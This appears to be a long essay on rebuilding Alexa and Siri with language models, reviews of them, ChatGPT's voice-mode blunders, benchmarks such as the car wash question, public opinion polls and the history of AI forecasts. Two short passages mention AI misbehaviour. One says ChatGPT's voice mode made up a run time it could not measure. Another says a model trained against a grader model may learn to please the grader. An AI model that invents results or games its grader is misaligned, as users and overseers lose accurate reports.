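A language model produces text, but a lamp or a timer needs an exact command. The set of commands that a program accepts from other programs is its API. When Amazon announced Alexa+, it explained that language models do not inherently support APIs and may answer the same question differently each time. Its engineers had to make such a model choose the right command out of thousands, within a second or two, for every request.

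Two people who worked on the new Alexa, the engineer Luu Tran and the product manager Sai Rupanagudi, explained how they did this at an Amazon conference. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, posted an automatic transcript of their talk. Rupanagudi's example was a request for a warning if nobody had fed his dog by noon. On their account, "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes" would go roughly like this:

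1. **Head start.** When the speaker detects the word "Alexa", software looks up the device, its time zone and the customer's account before the person has said anything else.
2. **Speech recognition.** A neural network turns the sound into text, as in the old design.
3. **Prompt.** Software assembles the text that the language model will read. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the household, recent conversation and the new request.
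4. **Choice of expert.** An expert is a piece of software for one kind of task. The model has to pick the one for timers over those for reminders or the calendar.
5. **Choice of command.** The model writes out one of that expert's commands and fills in its values, here 600 seconds.
6. **Countdown and reply.** An ordinary program and a speech synthesiser handle these, as before.

The model now chooses an expert and a command instead of an intent and its slots. Amazon still has to provide the commands, but nobody has to anticipate the sentences people will use. The model can also use several commands in a row and work out values that the person never mentioned. For the cook who wanted rice and fish to be ready together, if the rice needs 18 minutes and the fish 12, the model can say to start the rice now, and it can set a six-minute timer for when to start the fish.

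**Errors.** Tran thought that choosing the expert was probably the hardest and most important step, because the system can hardly recover from a mistake there. Errors also compound, as they did in the old design. Suppose the model makes each decision correctly 98 per cent of the time. A timer takes three decisions (the expert, the command and the duration), so it succeeds 94 per cent of the time (0.98³). The requests that make the best demonstrations are the most likely to fail, because they take more decisions. The request about the dog also involves a camera, a deadline, a daily schedule and a notification. If it takes ten decisions, it succeeds only 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰).

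Tran's team first tried to prevent mistakes by adding examples to the prompt, each showing a request and the correct command. Beyond a certain point, more examples made the model less accurate, because the prompt contained too much information and some examples conflicted. A list of the household's lamps helped with "turn on the lights" but made Alexa worse at playing music. Tran compared this to squeezing a balloon. Engineers who added rules to expert systems had a similar problem.

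The model can also invent facts about the home. Tran gave the example of a house with five speakers, where the model treats the house as having 67 and "plays" a song on one that doesn't exist. Something similar may have happened to the reviewer for Fortune (2025). Alexa+ said Spotify was playing when the house was silent, though the reviewer said a wrong setting could be the cause.

A language model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it has to write its output one token at a time, since each depends on those before it. Tran said that an output token took orders of magnitude longer than an input token. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a 15-token timer command takes 0.15 seconds. Writing 200 tokens of reasoning first adds two seconds. Customers expect a light to come on almost instantly, so Tran's team used reasoning only for finding faults.

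The engineers also saved time by putting the unchanging parts of the prompt first, so that the system could store and reuse the model's work on them. They had a small, fast model predict the command while a larger one checked it. This let Alexa start on the predicted command early, and the system discarded the prediction if it was wrong. Starting early only works for actions that are harmless or that Alexa can undo.

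Using the language model fewer times per request helped most. The team did this by merging sequences of small commands into single larger ones. This makes Alexa quicker, but engineers again have to anticipate which actions people will want together.

The model runs on expensive chips in a data centre, and running two models on the same request costs more than running one. An Echo owner who sets a timer brings Amazon no more money than before. Amazon therefore avoids large models where it can. Tran pointed out that understanding "Alexa, stop" doesn't require one, and Rausch said that Alexa now uses more than 70 models.

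The old Alexa was guaranteed to run the same command whenever it heard a given sentence. In the new one, the prompt changes with the household's devices and recent conversation, so the same words can trigger different commands on different days. Tran's team found that making the system more predictable also made it robotic, so they had to loosen it again. "It was not as trivial an upgrade as everyone originally thought", said Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, in a Verge article that Digitpatrox reposted.

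Home Assistant, free software for controlling a house, instead keeps both technologies. Its *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes a built-in assistant that handles a fixed list of commands, mostly for devices in the home, and a language model that users can add for open-ended questions. Commands such as turning on the lights then stay predictable, though someone who phrases one unexpectedly may still have to rely on the language model.

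### What reviewers found in Alexa+

The first reviews of Alexa+ were poor. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, quoted by 9to5Mac, found it "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks". The Verge's reviewer tested it at home and waited more than ten seconds for the weather or a song, although lights and the thermostat responded fast enough. Her command "Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes" had always worked on the original Alexa. In her account, which Siegler reproduces, Alexa+ sometimes said it would have to create a routine, which then didn't run, and sometimes turned the fan on but never turned it off. She tried a dozen times without getting a consistent result.

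Dan Wroclawski had a better experience with Alexa+ from October 2025. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), he writes that he no longer had to use the exact names of his devices. "Turn on the light over the sink" worked, and when he said that the bathroom was damp, the fan came on. He could adjust the lights, thermostat and blinds in one request, and describe a routine aloud instead of programming it in the app, such as turning on the garden lights if a camera detected movement at night. The old Alexa had often failed to understand his five-year-old son, who paused and repeated words, but the new one understood him almost every time.

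It also made mistakes that a human assistant would hardly make. It booked a restaurant but got both addresses wrong when he ordered a taxi through Uber, although it could give his home address correctly when asked. For weeks it did not recognise a motorised kitchen curtain that the old Siri had operated flawlessly.

In summer 2026, David Pogue filmed himself giving Alexa+ 135 tasks, many of them from Amazon's own list of things to try. It got about half of them right, he reported in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. It handled his calendar flawlessly, ordered an Uber and answered most factual questions well. But it could only read the temperature from his thermostats, not change it, and when he asked for a video about bicycle valves, it offered news of the Iran war.

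The most instructive failure came when Pogue asked Alexa+ for a plumber. It asked how soon he needed one and displayed four possible answers, including "ASAP". Pogue said "ASAP", and Alexa+ replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq". An intent-and-slot system would probably have got this right, because it would have had only the four answers to choose from.

The success rate on an ordinary day is probably higher than half. Pogue's tasks leaned towards new and ambitious features, and several music requests failed all because Alexa+ treated his paid Spotify account as a free one. Amazon told him that most customers had a better experience and that it was fixing several of the bugs, but it gave no success rate. But many of the failures involved things that Amazon had specifically invited people to try.

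### What reviewers found in Siri AI

Early testers of Siri AI were much happier. Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's presentation and concluded Siri was finally useful. The journalist Joanna Stern spent a week with the test version in June and also decided Siri was finally good, according to 9to5Mac's *Joanna Stern spent one week with new Siri AI*. Both tests were on Apple's phones and computers, where Siri can search the owner's messages and email.

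Multi-step requests often worked there too. In Tom's Guide's *Apple’s Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+ on Apple HomeView*, Mark Spoonauer asked Siri to find well-rated restaurants that served lunch for under $50 near a park in New York, and then to write a message with the address and best dish of each. Siri did both without a problem.

Simple actions were less reliable. BGR's *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* reports that Siri used the reviewer's email to answer a question about her holiday dates within seconds, but sometimes went silent after a request or responded on her phone when she was talking to her watch. When she dictated a message and Siri asked whether to send it, she said yes and nothing happened, though the same answer worked the second time.

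In November 2026 Apple began selling HomeView, a home-control screen, and reviewers were disappointed with Siri AI on the device. Tom's Guide reports that Stern found it unreliable at household tasks with several steps, and that it once did not open her front door even though it had recognised her face. Engadget found that its answers became generic when the owner's iPhone was out of range. Spoonauer's colleague ordered a pizza through Uber Eats with Alexa+, while Siri on the HomeView only offered to make a phone call. On the new Apple TV, a request for scary films suitable for children brought up *Alien* and *Seven*.

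How capable an assistant seems depends partly on which apps its maker has connected to it, because understanding a request isn't enough to carry it out. In *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, Singh (2026) describes using Siri in India to manage his to-do list in the app TickTick and to fill a basket at the grocery service Blinkit. Google's Gemini ignored his request to use TickTick and put the task in Google's own app. Singh credits Apple's staff in India, who had worked with local developers to make their apps compatible with Siri.

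### What the rebuilt assistants have to do with the merger

Harris was right that the old Siri's failures were a poor guide to what a new one would understand. The companies had tried for a decade to make people's requests fit a list of commands, and they largely solved that problem within a few years of adopting language models. Much of the solution came from models that other companies had not developed for Siri or Alexa. Siri uses Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude is one of the models behind Alexa+. Apple could catch up on years of other companies' research by signing a contract, which was impossible when each assistant depended on its own hand-written commands. Methods now spread quickly too. Tran said that his team and its suppliers had to invent a way to store unchanging prompts, and that nearly every model now comes with one.

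This is better evidence for shared methods than for the merging of separate fields. Understanding a request is a language task, and an advance in language processing made it possible. A model never trained on pictures might have improved Siri just as much. Siri's new camera features are more relevant because they combine vision with conversation, but their results are mixed. BGR's reviewer pointed her phone at a loudspeaker twice, and Siri identified it correctly once and mistook it for a much smaller model the other time.

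Raskin's claim that any advance in one part of AI is an advance in every part holds up less well. Alexa became better at conversation but, at least for a time, worse at running a fan for 15 minutes. Better chatbots did not make Alexa fast or consistent enough, so Amazon's engineers had to redesign commands and shorten prompts. They ended up using dozens of specialised models because no single model suited every job.

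Nobody can tell how much of the change in people's habits is due to language models, because Amazon also included Alexa+ in Prime, redesigned the Echo's screen, sold new devices and signed up partners such as Uber and OpenTable. Some of the new abilities come more from those partnerships than from the AI, since the old Alexa could already handle a simple request for a cab. Reviewers also compared the new Alexa with the old one largely from memory.

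A household could run a better test than any of these. In January 2026 the German technology site Apfelpage reported that a spoken command would switch a device from Alexa+ back to the old Alexa. Where that still works, a family could write down 200 ordinary requests, alternate between the two versions daily, and record how often each version succeeded and how long it took. The speakers, lamps and partner services would be nearly the same for both, so most of any difference in results would come from the software.

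## What the public sees of the current wave

ChatGPT, the best-known product of the new technology, has a voice too, and in April 2026 people were sharing videos of it getting simple things wrong. In one, a TikTok user asked it to time a mile run. It had no way to measure time, so it made up a result. Like Siri in the clip Harris and Raskin had played three years earlier, it could not reliably set a timer. Sam Altman called ChatGPT's problem "a known issue" on a podcast and guessed that a fix would take "maybe another year", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026).

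In other videos the voice mode fumbled a question about whether to walk or drive to the car wash (drive, because the car has to be there). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspected that many people did not know which model they were laughing at. He wrote that the voice mode ran on a "much older, much weaker model" than the text version, although people naturally expect an AI they can talk to to be the smartest one. When asked when its knowledge ended, it answered April 2024.

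A model can be wrong about itself, but other evidence also suggests that voice mode ran on an older model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* reports that voice used GPT-4o for subscribers and a smaller version for everyone else, when the text product had already moved to GPT-5.1. On 3 April 2026, a week before Willison's post, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the last ChatGPT plans that still offered it, but voice mode kept using a model from the same period as GPT-4o.

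### Newer models and the car wash

Much newer models also gave the car wash answer, so the age of the model does not fully explain it. The question came from a Mastodon user called Kévin, who put it to four assistants in February 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) records that all four, including ChatGPT and Claude, told him to walk the 50 metres.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) then asked each of 53 models the same question ten times. Only five said "drive" every time, among them Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 got it right seven times out of ten and GPT-5.2 never did, so someone who typed the question into ChatGPT that month might well have got the same bad advice as someone who spoke it. Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells a service that it says makes models more reliable, but it published the data from every run. It also had 10,000 people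 answer by pressing one of two buttons, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Some of the others were probably careless, but carelessness wouldn't explain GPT-5.2's wrong answers.

A model can also say "drive" without having thought about the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, checked for this by changing the errand. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk. A model that has learned to say "drive" whenever a car wash comes up gets the first question right and the second one wrong. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions like this and gave each model a score:

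selectivity = (how often it takes the precaution when the precaution is necessary) − (how often it takes it when it isn't)

A perfect score is 1, and a model that always says "drive" gets 0. The people who checked the questions scored 0.87, and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored slightly higher. GPT-5.4 took the precaution 92 per cent of the time when it was necessary and 31 per cent of the time when it wasn't, which gives 0.61. On questions of the car wash type, where the person has to bring an object along, GPT-5.4 answered only 47 per cent correctly.

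Li and colleagues also varied the distance, using seven models whose weights anyone can download. Six of them recommended walking to the car wash when it was close and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models should have recommended driving at every distance because the car had to be there, but this need made them only somewhat more likely to do so.

Models that overlook an obvious fact usually have the knowledge they needed. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added prices and distances that invited calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and rejected the request 54.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the distracting task,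 models that had failed could often state it. The researchers had selected requests that made a model fail, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

Willison was right about the voice mode, then, but the car wash was a poor example of what was wrong with it.

### The voice mode since April

OpenAI replaced its old voice model on 8 July 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the replacement, a model that listens and speaks at the same time and passes questions that need research or longer reasoning to one of the company's best text models, at first GPT-5.5. Free users got a smaller version. Willison, who had mostly stopped using the old voice mode because it was too weak for useful brainstorming, called the new one "very impressive". In the preview, it also interrupted him to laugh at things he hadn't meant as jokes. OpenAI seems to have reduced these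 interruptions after he complained.

Another update followed in October, according to Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026). OpenAI plans to remove the older voice modes from the settings on 11 December, though Infobae's *OpenAI anunció el fin de los modos de voz Advanced y Standard* (2026) reports that video calls and screen sharing will stay on the old technology for now.

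Willison's warning is therefore out of date for most conversations. It is less clear whether the new voice mode can time a run. OpenAI says it has "a better sense of time", which doesn't necessarily mean a working timer. GPT-5.5, which answered the voice mode's harder questions at launch, went along with more than half of Wu and colleagues' impossible requests.

OpenAI has good reason to fix these problems, because it expects people to use AI mainly by voice, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). But someone who watched the videos in April and laughed has little reason to try again in July.

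### Karpathy's two explanations

Willison was responding to a post by Andrej Karpathy about a growing gap between people's opinions of AI. Some people had tried a free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed their view from its silly mistakes. Others paid for the strongest models and used them all day for programming, mathematics or research, where progress in 2026 had been enormous. Karpathy thought the two groups were talking past each other. The free voice mode could fail a trivial question while OpenAI's best programming model spent an hour successfully reorganising a large program.

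His first explanation is that many people judge AI by old or free models. His second is that even the newest models have improved most at technical work. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* connects this to reinforcement learning, which works best where software can check the answers.

Suppose a company wants a model to write better programs. It sets a task, such as sorting a list of dates, and supplies tests that software can run. The model writes eight programs, and two pass. Each pass earns 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common method, the training software compares each attempt with that average. The passing programs are 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. It can repeat this for a huge number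 of tasks without anyone reading the code.

No such test exists for a condolence letter. A company can pay people to judge which of two letters is better, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree. It can use another model as the grader, but then the first model may learn to write what the grader scores highly, which isn't always what a grieving person would like. In 2025 there were rumours that OpenAI had a checker for all kinds of answers. The Decoder found that nothing concrete had come of them by the following spring.

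Karpathy also gave a commercial reason. Businesses pay well for programming, so AI companies assign most of their people to improving it.

The car wash question does not fit the second explanation very well, since a computer can easily check whether the answer is "drive". Nobody had thought to train models for it. Once the question became famous, a company could add a thousand similar questions to its training data, and the model might still tell people to walk to the tyre shop to have their car's tyres changed. Li and colleagues suspect that the publicity had already raised some of the scores they measured.

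### Who has used the best models

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026, according to a post by its head, Nick Turley, quoted by CIOL (2026). That is one subscriber for every 18 users. Probably even fewer people regularly use the strongest models, because a subscription doesn't necessarily include them. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* mentions a plan that OpenAI sells for about $5 a month in India and other poorer countries. Almost 90 per cent of users live outside the United States and Canada.

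In July, OpenAI counted more than 150 million weekly users of ChatGPT's speech features, three times the number of paying subscribers. The count includes people who only dictate messages and read the text model's answer.

These figures support the part of Karpathy's first explanation that concerns free models, but they come from only one company and leave out much of what people use at work. Free products also no longer necessarily use old models, since the free voice mode now draws on a fast version of GPT-5.5.

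The second explanation also fits what people do with chatbots. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a study of ChatGPT messages, reports that writing and practical guidance were the most popular uses, closely followed by looking for information. Over the study period, use shifted from work towards personal matters. Software can't grade the answers to most of these tasks, and older models often did them well enough already, which is partly why GPT-5 underwhelmed so many people.

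### Three opinions that polls mix together

Karpathy described people who laugh at AI and people who are amazed by it, but most of the American public seems to be in neither group. People can have a low opinion of AI because they think it doesn't work, because it works and they dislike what it does, or because they think it is advancing too fast. A better model would address the complaint that AI doesn't work but make the complaint about speed more urgent.

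Few pollsters ask people directly whether AI works, but how many people use it is some indication. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and asked whether they ever used "AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives the result as 49 per cent, and two years earlier it was 33 per cent. The figure leaves out people who only use a language model through a search page or an Alexa speaker and may not think of it as AI, which is an example of the AI effect. It also includes people who tried ChatGPT once and hated it.

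Pew also asked what people got out of AI, and TechYes' *Pew research ai chatbot usage advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of Americans thought it made them more productive and 28 per cent thought it kept them better informed. Even if everyone who felt more productive used chatbots, they would make up only 61 per cent of chatbot users (30 ÷ 49), so at least about two in five users had not noticed being more productive. This is the closest these surveys come to showing disappointment, and it is mild, since people also use chatbots for fun or out of curiosity.

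Dislike is much more common. In the same survey, 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and only 16 per cent a positive one, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Every year Pew also asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, appears in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) with the earlier results, in per cent:

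| | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Public concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT made language models famous. The models have improved enormously since then, but survey answers have hardly changed, so people do not seem to be revising their views with each release.

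Politics has changed people's survey answers about AI more than technology has. Since 2023, the share who are concerned about AI has risen from 46 to 56 per cent among Democrats and fallen from 59 to 49 per cent among Republicans. Both parties' voters have access to the same chatbots, so experience with them can't explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

The polls agree closely on the speed of AI development. In Pew's February survey, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too fast. In a poll by the AP news agency and the NORC research centre before the 2026 midterm elections, 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (AP, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

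People can say "too fast" without believing that AI is powerful. A teacher, for example, may say it because her school bought a chatbot she thinks is unreliable. But Pew's June survey also found that 71 per cent expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and most of them presumably think it will be able to do the work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, is worried that the promises about AI will come true. He told AP he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock, loading and unloading.

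People can also expect AI to help them personally but harm society. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026. More workers thought AI would make their own jobs easier than harder, but they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. On balance, respondents thought AI created more problems than it solved. Very few wanted to stop it completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down.

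The American public in 2026 is better described as wary than disappointed. When Harris gave his talk in March 2023, he said people had concluded from their experience with Siri that they had little to fear. But in Pew's figures for that year, half the country was already more concerned than excited about AI, so the attitude he described had either changed by the time he spoke or was about to.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the wariness either. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. According to TechYes, they are also the most likely to have used it, while older people use chatbots less and think less badly of them. We can't conclude that using AI turns people against it, because young people also have more of their careers ahead of them, which could also explain their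 pessimism. But the comparison makes it doubtful that a free month of the best model would win them over.

### Why the gains are slow to reach people

In Karpathy's account, programmers see the most progress, but even in their work, much of it doesn't reach everyone else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. MIT Sloan described the study in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

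As with radiologists, AI may be speeding up only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go on writing code and 64 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. If AI lets the programmer write the same code 2.8 times as fast, which is what a 180 per cent increase would mean at best, the release takes

64 + 36 ÷ 2.8 = 77 hours

and the team can produce 30 per cent more releases. The 36 hours are invented to match the result, so this is only a possible explanation. If AI wrote the code instantly, the team would still need 64 hours and could produce only 56 per cent more.

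The lack of additional downloads is a separate problem. People have limited time for new apps, and they don't gain more when a programmer releases three apps instead of two. An improvement can therefore help the programmer, help her employer less, and go unnoticed by the public.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Managers answered these questions about their own firms, and few can separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened in a year. The profit question also counts small and large effects equally, so the benefit may be growing at companies that already had one. Still,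 if agents were quickly making companies more profitable, more companies should have reported an effect.

Most American firms do not use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) discusses Census Bureau surveys in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, six percentage points a year, it would take almost five more years to reach half. New technologies often spread faster once they are familiar, so this is not a forecast. Each firm also counts equally in these figures, whether it has four employees or 40,000, so they understate how common AI is in people's working lives.

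### Judging AI by one's own life

Karpathy's first explanation makes the public's low opinion sound like a mistake that people could correct by paying for a better model. But OpenAI chose the model behind the voice button, and Willison thought it was not obvious to users that the model was old. A person who gets a silly answer to a simple question on her phone has learned something true about that product. If she wants to know whether to trust it with a recipe or a train connection, twenty questions of her own are better evidence than any score in research mathematics.

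If a shop assistant's employer doesn't use AI, her apps are no better than they were last year, and AI saves her a few minutes a week on emails, she has good grounds for saying that AI has not changed her life, even if it brings benefits in 2030. The figures from McKinsey and the Census Bureau suggest that many people are in her position.

A user's own experience can also make AI look better than it is. The videos of AI advising people to walk to a car wash were funny because anyone could see the mistake. If the same AI invents a plausible side effect of a medicine, the user may believe it and never find out that it was false.

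She also learns little from it about what other people can do with the best models. Karpathy mentioned in his post that these models could find and exploit security holes in computer systems. A person who has never opened a chatbot could still lose her medical records because somebody else used one to break into a hospital's computers.

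## Whether past disappointments are a good guide

People can tell from experience whether AI has helped them this year, but they need a forecast to judge whether it will help them in 2030, and AI forecasts have a poor reputation. How much they should doubt a new forecast depends on how closely the current wave of AI resembles the earlier ones that disappointed people.

### Eight disappointments and one open case

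The years in brackets are when people made the promises.

| | Promise | Method | Did an improvement spread to other tasks? | Did demonstrations match daily use? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving programs | Chess champion and new theorem by 1967 (1957) | Search guided by hand-written rules | No, each problem needed its own rules of thumb | No, programs worked in small play worlds | Late, by 30 years for chess |
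| Machine translation | Fast translation of Russian (1954) | Dictionary and grammar | No | No, the makers picked the sentences | Abandoned, later achieved by other methods |
| Perceptron | Recognises its surroundings without training (1958) | One layer of adjustable weights | No | No, it sorted simple images | Abandoned, later revived with more layers |
| Expert systems | Decisions as good as a professional's (about 1980) | Hand-written rules | No | Sometimes, as at DEC | Narrowed |
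| Fifth Generation | Computers people can talk to, by 1992 (early 1980s) | Logic programs on new hardware | No | It never reached daily use | Abandoned |
| Voice assistants | Help "just by asking" (2011) | Neural speech recognition, hand-written commands | Better speech recognition did, new commands did not | Only for simple jobs | Narrowed, then rebuilt |
| Driverless cars | Robotaxis by 2019 to 2021 (2015–2019) | Deep learning with maps and sensors | Partly, from city to city | No, rare scenes defeated them | Late, ongoing |
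| Radiology | AI better than radiologists by 2021 or 2026 (2016) | Deep learning | Little, most models detect one thing | No, accuracy fell at new hospitals | Late at best |
| Language models | Useful for nearly everything (since 2022) | Transformer, then reinforcement learning | Often, but unevenly | Partly | Ongoing |

Two faults recur among the eight earlier methods. The people giving demonstrations chose the tasks, while daily users brought whatever they needed. Each new task also required new work by hand, such as writing rules, defining commands or labelling another set of scans. Language models share the first fault, as reviewers of Alexa+ found, but largely avoid the second. A better language model usually writes better programs, translations and letters, and none of the earlier methods improved so broadly.

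Much of what people promised eventually arrived. Computers now beat the best chess players, translate Russian and drive passengers around Phoenix. These advances usually came late, and often through methods the original forecasters had not expected. Past disappointments are therefore better evidence about how long advances take than about what machines can eventually do.

A table of disappointments can't show how often AI disappoints, because it leaves out the successes. Dictation software and cheque readers, for example, did what their makers said they would.

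### What to compare AI with

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to help predict it. Suppose a builder estimates from the plans that a new kitchen will take six weeks, and a neighbour replies that the last five kitchens in the street took at least ten. The neighbour knows nothing about plumbing, but he may well be the better forecaster because he is relying on several recent, similar cases.

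A forecaster could compare language models with earlier waves of AI, but there have been only a few, and they were not much alike. She could also compare them with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades, or with consumer products that rapidly gained hundreds of millions of users, which rarely vanish. All three comparisons are defensible, and they lead to different forecasts. Harris's argument about the Siri clip amounts to a claim that Siri and language models do not belong in the same class.

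### Counting with Laplace's rule

Even someone who accepts the comparison with earlier waves has to turn it into a probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for this. If *s* of *n* past cases succeeded, then

chance that the next one succeeds = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that, before the first case, every possible success rate was equally likely. It therefore adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of failures never brings the estimated chance of success down to zero.

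A wave of AI succeeds if it delivers roughly what its promoters said it would, roughly when they said it would. By that standard, we can count four failed waves: the early programs and perceptrons, expert systems, voice assistants, and the deep learning forecasts about cars and radiology. With no successes in four cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next wave a (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 1 in 6, chance of success.

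That figure leaves out everything known about the present wave. Including this evidence means multiplying the starting odds of success, 1 to 5, by how many times more likely the evidence would be in a wave that succeeds than in one that fails. If it would be five times more likely, the odds become 5 to 5, or a 1 in 2 chance.

Both inputs are open to dispute:

| Record of past waves | Laplace's rule alone | Evidence 2 times likelier | 5 times | 20 times |
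|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four failures | 17% | 29% | 50% | 80% |
| Five failures, adding software agents | 14% | 25% | 45% | 77% |
| Eight failures, counting each row above separately | 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| Three failures and one success, counting driverless taxis as a success | 33% | 50% | 71% | 91% |

The second row comes from *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (2025), in which Pitkäranta and Hyvönen argue that histories of AI omit a whole wave. From the 1990s, researchers promised software agents that would carry out tasks for their owners on the web, and later a Semantic Web whose pages such programs could interpret. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen examined 16 published illustrations of AI's ups and downs, and none showed software agents or the Semantic Web as a boom, so people who count AI's waves are usually counting only the ones historians remembered.

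In judging whether this wave is different, the strength of the evidence matters more than the amount. Rising test scores are fairly weak evidence, because companies train models for the tests and would probably raise the scores even in a wave that was going to fail. Improvement at tasks that nobody trained a model for is stronger evidence, since earlier methods hardly ever achieved it. Two pieces of evidence also count separately only if they are independent, so two benchmarks that both depend on programming skill are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

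Laplace's rule has its own weakness. In 1956 there had been no earlier waves, so the rule would have given the first one a chance of success of (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or 1 in 2. That was too high for a field with a handful of working programs. The rule is useful for showing that four failures are not many, but its figure of 17 per cent is too rough to rely on.

### Why a new method is not enough

People have said "this time is different" about AI before, and they were often right about the technology. Expert systems contained the knowledge that earlier programs lacked, and deep learning removed the need to write rules for what a pedestrian looks like. But each wave fixed the main fault of the one before and then ran into another, such as the effort of maintaining rules or the number of rare situations on the road.

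We should therefore expect a new method in both successful and failed waves. In Laplace's example, it would multiply the odds by about 1 and leave the chance at 1 in 6. Harris and Raskin need to point to a feature that failed waves lacked, and a good candidate is that improvements on one task now spread to others.

The forgotten wave of software agents in the 1990s shows how persuasive a new method can be. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 article warning that an organisation that ignored software agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". Its author conceded a few years later that expectations had been too high. In December 2024 Satya Nadella of Microsoft predicted that AI agents would take over the logic of business software. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen do not conclude that he is wrong, because the failure of the 1990s agents doesn't prove anything about agents built on language models.

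Some people in the second boom remembered the first. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Patrick Winston, who ran AI research at MIT and told Fortune magazine in 1982, "We're being whipsawed by our history". Winston said that scarce funding had once forced researchers to exaggerate, and he feared that a fad would now create romantic expectations and lead to another disappointment. His warning came true, and people who had invested in Lisp machines lost money.

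### How good the forecasts were

According to a popular joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested a similar claim by collecting 95 dated predictions. The most common predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. If people in 1960 and people in 2010 both predicted AI in twenty years, at least one group was badly wrong.

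Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Writers still repeat this finding, but AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that it rests on a spreadsheet error. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or a philosophical argument. Armstrong and Sotala apparently read it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert, so several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Both researchers accept the correction.

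Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54 per cent of predictions put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among people outside the field and its circle of futurists. The groups differ, although the samples are small. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the specialists may already have been optimistic before they became experts.

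Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether the early hype was as widespread as people remember. He read histories of AI and traced famous predictions to their original sources. He concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers exaggerated it. For example, the disputed Minsky forecast comes from a careless Life article, which gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

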